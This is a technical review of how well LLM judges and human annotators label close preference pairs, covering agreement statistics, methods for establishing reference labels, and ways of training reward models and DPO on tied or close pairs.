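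Agreement between the judge and people was 75.3% for slides from different agents, but 65.1% when the same agent made both slides, one by writing code directly and the other with a specialised PowerPoint toolkit. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge and people disagree most on the closest comparisons. The judge and people may also have used different criteria, which could explain some of the gap. The judge deducted points because the toolkit's slides lacked proper connectors between shapes, while people seem to have cared more about how the slides looked. For two of the five agents, people ranked the toolkit's slides higher but the judge's average scores put them lower, a disagreement that more runs of the judge would not fix.

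### Spot checks of machine-made preference data

When an LLM labels an entire preference dataset, people can check only a small part of it. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4 to label a Chinese dataset of about 262,000 samples that they built with TaP. GPT-4 scored each pair of responses side by side for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then scored them again in reverse order. The response with the higher average score was labelled as preferred. Jin and colleagues chose side-by-side scoring because LLMs that scored responses one at a time often gave similar responses identical scores. Side-by-side scoring produces a winner for more of those pairs, but people might not choose the same one.

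Three students judged 300 randomly chosen pairs as a spot check. GPT-4 agreed with the students 79%, 89% and 84% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other or more often, which is reassuring about the dataset as a whole.

It is much weaker evidence about close pairs, which were probably rare in the sample because Jin and colleagues had picked dissimilar responses. They also don't report a separate figure for pairs on which the students disagreed. Some mismatches will be the students' own mistakes, so a better estimate of the number of wrong labels would start from the pairs on which all three students contradicted GPT-4.

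A spot check of close pairs needs its own sample and error count. If annotators check 100 close pairs and find no wrong labels, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and that assumes they would notice any error. The annotators shouldn't see the machine's label before they answer, because someone in a hurry may simply accept it.

The same advice applies to pairs whose labels come from the way a program built them.

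### Agreement between judges

Jin and colleagues also had five other LLMs judge the 300 pairs. Any two of the six LLMs agreed on 89.6% to 96.0% of the pairs, with an average of 92.7%. The students agreed with each other less often, but this doesn't show that the LLMs are more accurate.

Two LLM judges would agree on about 93% of pairs if each were right on 96% of them and made its mistakes independently. They would also agree on about 93% if each were wrong on 17 pairs out of 100 and they had 13 or 14 of those mistakes in common. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show which case is closer to the truth.

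LLMs may share mistakes, because many learn from overlapping text and similar human feedback. If all six favour the longer answer, they will agree whenever length determines their choice, whether or not the longer answer is better. This matters most on close pairs, where even a weak preference for length can decide the choice. Adding a seventh LLM with the same preference would make the panel look more certain without making it more accurate.

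A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses three times each. LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen for 92.3%. But the correlation with the average score from nine human annotators was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. On a 100-point scale, LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

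These correlations may not carry over to stronger judges, and all the responses came from a small GPT-2 model. The nine annotators' ratings also had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, which is unusually high for judgements of this kind and worth replicating. But we don't need an experiment to know that a consistent judge can still disagree with humans, since a program that gives every response 50 out of 100 is perfectly consistent.

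### Tests for replacing an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets out a formal test of whether an LLM can replace human annotators, which compares the LLM with people on a modest number of items that people have labelled. Across ten datasets and six LLMs, the LLMs sometimes passed. The test was designed for data in which the same people label every item, which is unusual in preference datasets.

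*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and several human labels for each, then replaces one of the human labels with the LLM's. The LLM passes this one-sided test if agreement within the mixed panel is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human panel. About 100 items were often enough, and LLMs passed in about half of the real-world set-ups.

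A team that uses such a test on preference pairs should run it separately on the close ones. In the invented table, the judge agrees with people 1.2 points less often than people agree with each other across all pairs. Replacing one person in a panel of three with the judge affects two of the three pairings, so the panel's average agreement falls by only 0.8 points. The judge would easily pass if the team allowed a drop of 2 points. On the close pairs alone, average agreement would fall by 6.7 points, and the judge would fail if the sample were large enough.

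The difference is even harder to see in a larger panel. In a panel of five, only four of the ten pairings include the judge, so the same judge would lower agreement on close pairs by 4 points. The allowed drop should therefore be smaller for a larger panel.

The test also has a limit that a larger sample can't remove. If people have no shared preference on a set of pairs, two of them will agree half the time, and so will a person and a judge that picks at random. The random judge would pass the test. A pass on close pairs therefore means little unless the all-human panel agrees more often than chance.

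### When the judge and a split panel disagree

Suppose three of five people choose response A, and the judge chooses B. The usual check counts this as an error. That is reasonable if most people do prefer A, because even a slim majority is some evidence of what the next person would choose. If a judge sides with the minority more often than another person would, it is missing something that affects people's choices.

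Nakamura and colleagues argue that when an LLM disagrees with a human label, the LLM may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or both answers may be defensible, and that comparing the LLM with a single label can't show which. They found that LLMs departed from human labels mostly on texts that people also disagreed about, so they think researchers shouldn't automatically treat a mismatch as the model's mistake.

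They also tested whether unclear rules had caused the disagreement by rewriting one study's rules with clearer definitions and instructions for mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent LLMs also came closer to the students, although two small models did worse with the longer rules. Much of the original disagreement had therefore come from the instructions.

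The argument is weaker for preferences than for classifying texts. A clearer rule can settle whether a speech counts as being about taxes, but someone who prefers short answers will still prefer them unless the rule tells her to ignore length. The agreement rates also warrant caution because Nakamura and colleagues drafted parts of the rules with GPT-5.5, one of the 13 LLMs they tested, which may have made the rules easier for LLMs to apply.

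Treating a split panel's majority as the only right answer can also lead a team to choose the wrong judge. *Beyond correlation* (2024) and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) both study how human uncertainty affects the measured quality of a judge. The second paper deals with items that have more than one correct rating. It found that the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected when the researchers allowed for multiple correct ratings.

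For example, suppose one response is better in 80 out of 100 pairs and neither is better in the other 20, but annotators had to choose a response every time.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 pairs with a better response | 74 | 78 |
| Answer on the 20 equal pairs | Picks the longer response | Calls a tie |
| Matches with the majority on the equal pairs | 12 | 0 |
| Total if only the majority's choice counts | 86 | 78 |
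| Total if any answer counts on equal pairs | 94 | 98 |

Judge Y is more accurate on comparisons that have a right answer, but Judge X gets the higher score on the usual measure because its choices match the annotators' slight preference for longer responses. A team can avoid this by letting annotators mark ties, or by asking them whether each response is acceptable as well as which is better.

Accepting either answer when annotators are evenly split is too lenient, because it can hide a judge's bias. Suppose people split evenly on each of 100 pairs that contain a long response and a short one. One judge picks the long response in 50 pairs, and another picks it in 90. Both match a randomly chosen annotator half the time, and all their choices would be accepted. But if the long responses all come from the same model, the second judge gives that model a 90% win rate even though people are evenly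 divided. The LLM judge in *Diverging Preferences* had a similar bias, towards responses that comply with requests.

When human annotators disagree about a pair, a team should check which kinds of response the judge favours, as well as how often it agrees with an annotator. The team can group the pairs by features such as length, refusal or the model that wrote the response, then compare the share of the judge's choices that go to responses with each feature with the share of human votes. Individual mismatches matter little for comparing models if the two shares are similar, but if the judge favours a feature much more than people do, the mismatches add up to an error even though none is clearly wrong on its own.

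Sometimes the judge disagrees with the panel because it has detected an error that the panel missed, such as the wrong dose in the paracetamol pair. The disagreement still lowers the judge's score, and the team will find out that the judge was right only by looking up the dose.

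## Choosing another reference when people cannot see the difference

If most annotators overlook the word "eighteen" in the paracetamol pair, asking more annotators won't produce a better label. The team needs another way to establish which answer is right, and can use an answer key, a deliberately inserted error, an expert's list of mistakes, a rubric, or a tool that helps annotators check facts. Each method works for only some close pairs.

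### Errors that annotators miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. Crowdworkers looked for errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 of the responses themselves.

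| Instruction about tone | Responses in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers in ordinary responses, and about a tenth as many in authoritative ones. The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 48 to 59 responses per row, so the table doesn't show that authoritative responses contained more errors than ordinary ones. But chance can't explain how few errors the crowdworkers found in the authoritative responses.

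Crowdworkers may have missed errors partly because they worked quickly. They earned 60p for checking two responses for seven kinds of error, and the median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which means they typically spent less than three minutes on the task. That is too short to look up every claim, so they probably relied on how trustworthy each response sounded. The experiment therefore shows what people miss when they hurry, which may be much more than they would miss if they had an hour.

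In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues had different crowdworkers rate the overall quality of responses. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The effect of factual errors may look small partly because the researchers relied on crowdworkers to identify them, and the crowdworkers missed some.

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied about 5,000 Chatbot Arena votes that picked a winner. They described each response by 29 properties. They measured length by counting words and used GPT-4-Turbo to assess the other properties, such as politeness and the number of errors. They then estimated how each property affected the choice, all else being equal.

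| The response has fewer | Chance that people prefer it | Chance that GPT-4-Turbo prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49% | 50% |
| Moderate errors | 52% | 58% |
| Severe errors | 63% | 76% |

People hardly reacted to anything but severe errors, but the comparison with GPT-4-Turbo favours the model. GPT-4-Turbo had also identified the errors, so any it missed don't count against it. It is also a single judge, whereas the human votes came from many people with different tastes and habits, which pulls the human estimates towards 50%.

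### Whether people still miss them

Both studies used models that are now old, but people still miss errors in the answers of newer ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowdworkers to check 1,918 single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. The crowdworkers, who could search the web, classified 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6%. More careful human raters provided the correct labels, so people could find these errors, but a typical crowdworker often missed them.

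More careful annotation also misses errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as consistent with their source texts. An LLM suggested possible errors, and researchers checked each suggestion and confirmed errors in 128 of the summaries.

These newer results don't isolate the effect of a confident tone, so the effect found in 2023 may be stronger or weaker with today's models and with expert annotators. But they show that a human label is weak evidence that a response contains no errors.

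Replacing people with an LLM judge would introduce other mistakes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), LLM judges favoured the more sycophantic of two responses about 75% to 85% of the time, while people favoured it about half the time.

### Checkable answers

The simplest alternative is to use questions with known answers and have a program compare each response with the answer key or run its code. One test of this kind, PPE Correctness, has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). Its questions cover university subjects, maths, code and instructions that a program can check.

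In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) turned questions like these into 350 close pairs. They asked GPT-4o each question several times and kept those it answered correctly only some of the time. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect response. Because the same model wrote both, they have a similar style, and a judge can't simply favour the stronger model.

Answer keys can produce wrong labels too. The program sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its formatting, so Tan and colleagues had a second model check each response and removed those on which the model and the program disagreed. Neither check covers the reasoning that leads to an answer. With ten multiple-choice options, a guess is right about one time in ten, so a response that guesses correctly may be labelled better than one that reasons well but makes a mistake in the last line.

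JudgeBench shows each judge every pair of responses in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts or two ties as wrong. A judge that guessed at random between the two responses each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, while one that always followed a cue unrelated to correctness, such as length, would score about 50%. A score of 50% is therefore more likely to mean that the judge has a consistent but useless preference than that it is guessing.

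An answer key settles close pairs in which one final answer is wrong. It can't rank two correct explanations or two cover letters.

### Pairs with an inserted error

A team can also take a good response and add a mistake. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write both versions. In one pair, both responses explain Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct response says that it illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition".

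A reward model gave the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. If its scores followed the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap would mean a 50.2% chance of preferring the correct response. A longer version of the wrong response scored 4.66, which would give it a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

To measure this effect of style, Liu and colleagues wrote each response in three ways: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. They compared every correct version with every wrong version. When the wrong response had the more elaborate style, a leading reward model of 2024 chose correctly in only 46.6% of pairs. This would be hard to detect with a benchmark that uses human labels, because the annotators may be drawn to the same style.

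Inserting an error into a response doesn't always produce a usable pair. People checked that each original response was correct and that each altered one contained an error. For the general chat questions, fewer than 200 of 519 prompts passed. This check is easier than judging the pair blind, because the checkers know that one response should contain a mistake and can look for it.

For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary responses as well as ones from models told to make subtle mistakes. They labelled a response as accurate or inaccurate only if two LLMs independently agreed. This is cheaper than having people check everything, but it tends to remove the errors that are hardest to detect, which matter most in a test of close pairs.

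Inserted errors can show whether an annotator or a judge notices a known difference, but they are weaker evidence about the mistakes that models make on their own. A model told to get a fact wrong may change a single word, whereas a model that misunderstands a topic may write several paragraphs that are consistent with each other and all wrong.

### Marking errors

Experts can list the errors in each response, and the team can prefer the response with fewer or less serious errors. This method works for natural responses, including long ones, and shows why one response lost.

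The annotators for *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors, were native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They highlighted each error, explained it and rated its severity as high, medium or low. Two LLMs searched the same responses for errors that people might have missed. A second annotator checked every error found by a person, and both annotators checked those found by an LLM. The dataset includes only errors that all the human checkers agreed on.

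That rule makes the remaining errors more trustworthy, but it also removes real errors that one checker fails to recognise. In a close pair, a single missing error may change which response the reference label favours. Two people marking the same text also often choose different passages. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports low overlap between the errors that its two human annotators marked.

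Annotators may also mark fewer errors if it gives them more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed AI-made annotations of emissions tables. When they had to correct anything they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and left more errors in place. It is better to let one person mark errors and ask another to fix them.

The team still has to decide how many points to deduct for serious and minor errors. Suppose response A has one serious error and response B has three minor ones, and each minor error loses 1 point. B wins if a serious error loses 5 points, but A wins if it loses 2. An error count also doesn't measure insight or warmth, so a dull but accurate response gets a perfect score.

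### Rubrics

A rubric splits "which is better?" into several questions. It is most useful when annotators disagree about a pair because they are using different criteria.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared answers to legal questions one criterion at a time. If the supplied documents contained the answer, the criteria were, in order, whether the response attempted an answer, whether the documents supported it, whether it was correct and whether it was complete. The first criterion on which the responses differed decided the label. If the documents did not contain the answer, a response that declined to answer beat one that tried.

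This rule gave a winner in 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. The researchers discarded the other 66% as ties. Many of the tied responses probably differed in ways readers would care about, such as clarity, but the rubric didn't cover those differences.

The alternative to a fixed order is to weight the criteria and add up the scores. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) does this with LLM judges on JudgeBench. In one example, scoring the responses directly produced a tie, while the weighted criteria favoured response A. But breaking a tie isn't necessarily an improvement, because two responses' totals will nearly always differ a little if there are enough criteria. Weighting also allows a polite tone to make up for a wrong fact, which a fixed order with correctness first does not.

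Annotators may struggle to judge each criterion separately, and may give a response they dislike low marks on all of them. Hosking and colleagues showed people some responses that belonged to a different prompt. People marked these as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither fault depends on the prompt.

A rubric lists what an annotator should look for but doesn't give the answer. The audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* addressed this by showing annotators a reference answer beside the two responses. The annotators judged correctness first, and considered length, fluency and formatting only if the responses were otherwise tied.

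### Helping annotators check

Software can highlight the words that differ between two responses. For the paracetamol pair, this would make "eight" and "eighteen" almost impossible to miss. It wouldn't show which number is right, and it would be little help with two paraphrases, where nearly every word would be highlighted. Gooding and colleagues tried highlighting repeated words rather than differences, and it didn't improve agreement.

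Jain and colleagues built a more ambitious aid, an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences overall, but on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where it was least confident. A majority vote of unassisted people was right on 71.3% of those 280. Using human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

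The researchers then gave people various parts of the fact-checker's output for the uncertain sentences. Search results and quoted evidence helped most, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This implies people got about 85% of the uncertain sentences right. Showing people the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much, so they copied its mistakes.

Explanations aren't always harmful. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people followed wrong advice no more often when an explanation quoted the evidence and showed how it supported the AI's verdict than when they had no explanation. The researchers warn that selective quotation could still mislead people.

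As Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that suggested an answer made them less accurate. A team that relies on assistance should therefore keep testing it on items with known answers. These experiments used single sentences, so they don't show how much the same tools would improve a choice between two whole responses.

### When several answers are right

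The methods above are meant to find a difference that should decide the pair, but some pairs have no such difference. RewardBench 2 groups the question about rainbow colours with others like it in a set called Ties.

Suppose a reward model gives the right answers "red" and "green" 3.0 and 2.6, and the wrong answer "brown" 2.5. The model gets credit for scoring both right answers above the wrong one, but loses credit because the gap between "red" and "green" (0.4) is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown" (0.1). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.4 predicts that 60% of people would prefer "red" to "green", and there is no good reason to expect that.

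Some models that are good at finding the right answer do badly on Ties. Among the top models in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, one small reward model scored 96.6% on spotting off-topic answers but only 67.4 on Ties. The highest Ties score among them, 90.6, came from the model ranked third overall.

Human votes would make a poor reference for these questions. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". The two replies were often nearly the same, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across all prompts. Some voters may have liked the friendlier reply, but many of the choices were probably arbitrary.

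People wrote and checked the Ties questions by hand, which is practical for questions about rainbow colours but much harder for two essays of equal merit. Researchers also sometimes leave the set out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, excludes all 102 questions because they don't fit its evaluation method. A good result on the rest of RewardBench 2 doesn't show that a judge can recognise equally good answers.

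### One wrong figure, judged three ways

Suppose the two paracetamol answers are identical except that the dangerous one says "eighteen" and ends with "I hope you feel better soon." One annotator in five notices the wrong figure and chooses the safe answer. The others think the answers give the same advice, and 70% of them choose the friendlier one.

If the team asks for a preference, the safe answer gets 44% of the votes, with 20% of all votes coming from people who notice the figure and 24% from people who don't. A panel of three will prefer the dangerous answer 59% of the time, and a panel of 101 will prefer it 89% of the time, because a larger panel reflects the majority's mistake more reliably.

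Next, the team tries a rubric that gives up to 5 points each for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. An annotator who misses the figure gives the safe answer 19 points and the dangerous but friendlier answer 20. An annotator who notices it gives the dangerous answer 1 for accuracy, so its total falls to 16. On average, the dangerous answer still scores higher, with 19.2 points to the safe answer's 19. Putting accuracy first wouldn't help the annotators who missed the figure, since they would rate the two answers as equally accurate and choose by tone.

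The rubric works much better if it asks whether the response gives a limit of eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours. An annotator then only has to compare the text with that number. But whoever wrote the question had to look up the limit.

**Checking** takes only one person. The usual adult limit is 4 grams in 24 hours, or eight 500 mg tablets, and eighteen tablets would contain 9 grams. The team therefore prefers the safe answer, however people voted. If both answers had given the right limit, the check would have ended in a tie, and the team could have used people's preference for the friendlier ending to break it.

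### Whether a checked label is still a preference

One objection to all these methods is that they replace what people want with what designers can verify. Exam questions and coding puzzles are easy to check, so benchmarks contain a lot of them. A team that chooses a judge by its score on such a benchmark may get one that is good at assessing maths answers but poor at assessing whether a response would comfort someone.

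The order of the criteria is also a choice that users might reject. Li and colleagues found that Arena voters clearly disliked responses in which a model admitted its limits. The legal rubric ranks such a response higher when the documents don't contain the answer. A developer may have good reasons to follow the rubric, but it can't then claim that the label shows what users preferred.

The usual reply is that people want correct answers and would change their choice if someone showed them the error. This is almost certainly true for the wrong dose, but the evidence is more mixed for ordinary mistakes.

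In a small check for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared pairs of answers with the relevant background text in front of them. They often saw no difference, calling 39 of 96 comparisons equal. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), they preferred the answer that an LLM judge had scored as more correct, so people tend to favour correctness when they see a difference.

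Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings were more closely related to errors when the same person had just searched for those errors. Finding an error may lower someone's opinion of a response, or people who dislike a response may report more errors in it.

Knowing about a flaw doesn't always change an LLM judge's choice. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 wrong verdicts on pairs designed to mislead a judge. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weakness of the worse response but still chosen that response. People might behave differently, but some errors don't matter to them. A parent who wants a bedtime story about Columbus may prefer the more charming one even after learning that it gets the year wrong.

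A team can test on its own pairs whether people would change their choice if they knew about the error. It asks annotators to choose, shows them the error with a source, and asks them to choose again. Other annotators see a note of the same length about a harmless difference, to measure how many people switch just because their choice was questioned. If many more people switch after seeing the error than after seeing the harmless note, the checked label is a better guide to what they want than their first answer was. If most people understand the error and keep their choice, the team should record accuracy and preference as separate labels.

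## Using close pairs as training data

When annotators have to choose between two very similar responses, many of their choices are guesses, and the usual training methods treat guesses the same as firm preferences. Most developers avoid this problem by discarding close pairs. That works reasonably well, but it discards more of the data as the responses get better, including some pairs whose differences matter.

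### What a model learns from a forced label

Suppose an annotator has to choose between the two sentences about boiling water and picks the first. The standard Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the first sentence's score moves further ahead, so training pushes the scores apart even if the annotator saw no difference. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gives to the opposite choice, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.12 when the first sentence is already 2 points ahead.

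If ten people judge a pair of responses and the developer trains on every judgement, the opposing votes limit the gap between the two responses' scores. A 5 to 5 vote gives a gap of zero, and a 6 to 4 vote gives a gap of about 0.4. But if the developer first reduces the 6 to 4 vote to a majority label, the four opposing votes no longer limit the gap, and training treats the pair the same as one on which all ten people agreed.

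Most pairs in large datasets have only one label, so only guesses on other pairs that the model treats as similar can balance out a guess. The guesses balance out only if people guess at random and don't, for example, favour the longer response.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It scores each response as β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the model writes the response, π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant. It then applies the standard loss to the gap between the two responses' scores. A forced label therefore makes the language model itself more likely to write one boiling-water sentence and less likely to write the other.

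### How reward models score human ties

*Diverging Preferences* checked whether reward models give similar scores to responses that people consider equal. It trained models based on Llama-3-8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority label or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. It also tested Skywork, a larger public reward model, on MultiPref. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher.

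| Reward model | Test data | Annotators agreed on a winner | Most annotators called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Trained on majority labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained on every label | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Trained on majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Trained on every label | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

On ties, the model's average probability for the response it prefers should ideally be close to 0.5. Some excess is unavoidable, because this probability can't fall below 0.5 and even tiny random differences between the scores raise the average. A pair can also count as a tie when most, but not all, annotators call it one. If three of MultiPref's four annotators call a tie and the fourth prefers response A, then A has 62.5% of the vote when ties count as half-wins. An average of 0.58 may therefore not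 be a mistake.

Skywork's 0.76 is harder to justify. It corresponds to a score gap of about 1.2, the gap a reward model should predict when three quarters of people prefer the same response.

Training on every label made the models less decisive about both ties and agreed pairs. The models trained for the experiment gave agreed pairs score gaps roughly 1.5 to 2.2 times as large as those on ties, so their scores contain some information about which pairs are ties. The gaps on diverging pairs were about as large as those on agreed pairs, so the scores contain almost no information about which pairs divide people.

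### How much harm wrong labels do

Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's public preference data. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. The last column of the table below is a calculation from the Bradley-Terry model, not one of Wu's measurements.

| Labels swapped at random | Fall in accuracy | Predicted score gap on a pair that starts at 2 |
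|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 1.0 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.6 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0 |

As more of the labels were wrong, the average score gap shrank steadily, but accuracy barely changed until the labels were nearly random. Wu estimates that the gap halves with 16% wrong labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 33% for one with 2 billion.

This is roughly what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If a share s of the labels is swapped at random, a probability p becomes

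$$p' = 0.5 + (1-2s)(p-0.5)$$

Wrong labels move every preference probability towards one half, but none crosses it until half of the labels are wrong. The reward model can therefore still rank the responses correctly, and accuracy depends only on the ranking. A developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss a batch of careless labels.

Whether the smaller gaps matter depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the developer uses them only to pick the best of several responses, only the order matters. In reinforcement learning, smaller gaps make the reward weaker relative to the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, but the developer can reduce the penalty to compensate.

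Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Their picks beat random picks by less as the share of wrong labels grew. However, the grader was a reward model trained on the original labels, which gave an advantage to models trained on those same labels.

When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, most of the signal remained, but swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps removed nearly all of it. Compared with a small model trained on the original labels, small models trained on the swapped labels reversed the order of 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second.

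One would expect swapped labels to do more harm on clear pairs than on close ones. For example, a dataset might have 100 pairs with one label each. On 30 of them 90% of people would choose the more popular response, on 40 of them 70% would, and on the other 30 only 52% would. About 71 of the labels would then favour the more popular response. Swapping the labels on the 30 closest pairs would lower that number only to about 69. Swapping them on the 30 clearest pairs would lower it to about 47, so most labels would favour the less popular response.

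Wu suggests that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns. A pair with a small gap between the model's scores produces a larger training update than one the model already ranks confidently and correctly. But the largest updates come from labels that contradict the model's scores, such as a swapped label on a clear pair.

The appendix to Wu's paper defines the gap used to report results (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's), but doesn't state which model measured the gaps used to select pairs, or whether negative gaps counted as small. If they did, the "smallest" gaps would include pairs where that model scored the rejected response higher. Swapping those labels would make them match the model's scores, which should make the pattern easier to learn. Accidentally reversing the two conditions would also produce the reported result, though the paper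 contains no evidence that this happened. The experiment is weak evidence that wrong labels on close pairs are especially harmful until someone repeats it and reports how they selected the pairs.

### Four ways to treat close pairs

The main treatments differ in the score gap that they aim for on a close pair, and in the labels they need.

| Treatment | Intended score gap on a close pair | What the developer needs |
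|---|---|---|
| Discard the pair | None | A way to identify close pairs |
| Use a loss that allows ties | Zero if the label is a tie | Tie labels |
| Infer preference strength | Smaller than on a clear pair | A measure of strength, such as agreement among annotators |
| Predict a distribution of scores | Depends on how the annotators' answers are spread | Ideally, every annotator's answer |

### Discarding close pairs

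Meta discarded close pairs when it trained Llama 3 in 2024. For DPO, it kept only pairs in which annotators had marked the chosen response as better or significantly better. Alibaba's Qwen2 team produced clear pairs by sampling several responses from the model and having a reward model pick the best and the worst.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping close pairs and training on them with ordinary DPO. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and the one with the slightly higher score counted as the winner. For summaries, they used a DPO-trained model to find the closest pair for each prompt.

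Adding the tied pairs made the translations and summaries worse at almost every level of drift from the original model. This supports discarding them, although automatic scores, not people, determined which pairs counted as ties. The tied pairs also usefully kept the trained model closer to the original, because the ideal DPO model should leave the ratio of two responses' probabilities unchanged when the responses are equally good.

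The models trained only on clear pairs handled new ties badly. At a β of 0.1, their score gaps on held-out translation ties averaged only 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2. A gap of 5 implies a 99% probability that one translation is better, so the models assigned near-certain preferences to most ties, in varying directions. DPO scores come from the language model's own probabilities, so training had made the model much more likely to write one of two equally good translations and much less likely to write the other.

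### Losses that allow ties

A tie-aware loss replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula. If the label is a win, the loss is −log P(win), which pushes the scores apart. If the label is a tie, the loss is −log P(tie), which pulls the scores together because it is lowest when they are equal.

Chen and colleagues used these losses to train models on both clear and tied pairs. The resulting translations and summaries were about as good as those from ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and the models stayed closer to the original model. They also classified ties correctly much more often. The table gives the results for held-out translation pairs at a β of 0.1, using the Rao-Kupper formula to classify each gap as a win or a tie.

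| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Ties classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% |

A developer who only wants better output therefore gains little by keeping the ties instead of discarding them. With the ties kept, though, the model changes less during training and its score gaps are more sensible.

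Liu, Ge and Zhu make a theoretical case for recording ties in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024). They assume that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model but have no tie button, so they pick at random whenever they would have called a tie. The probability of choosing A is then P(A) + ½P(tie), and a reward model that fits the Bradley-Terry formula to those choices will underestimate the score gap. Dropping the ties would make the model overestimate it. The following figures assume that equally good responses tie half the time.

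| True score gap | Estimate if annotators guess on ties | Estimate if the developer drops ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.80 |

Like Wu's random swaps, both errors change how far apart the two responses score, but not which one scores higher. The size of the gap matters when a developer weighs the reward against something else.

Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for datasets that have no tie labels. During training, it works out how much the guesses have shrunk each gap and adjusts the loss. On a model with 160 million parameters, this raised accuracy from 53.3% to as much as 60.4%. However, all four reported accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test of about 240 pairs. The gain would then be 17 pairs, which could be due to chance. With a larger model, the corrected version won 55.8% of the comparisons that one LLM judge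 decided and 53.7% of those that another decided.

They could not test their tie-aware loss on ties labelled by people because they had no dataset that contained them, which they name as their main limitation. Instead, they had two LLMs label ties in Anthropic's data. One found 847 and the other 3,553 among more than 160,000 pairs, or about 0.5% and 2%. People on Chatbot Arena call ties far more often, so the LLMs probably marked a much narrower set of pairs than people would.

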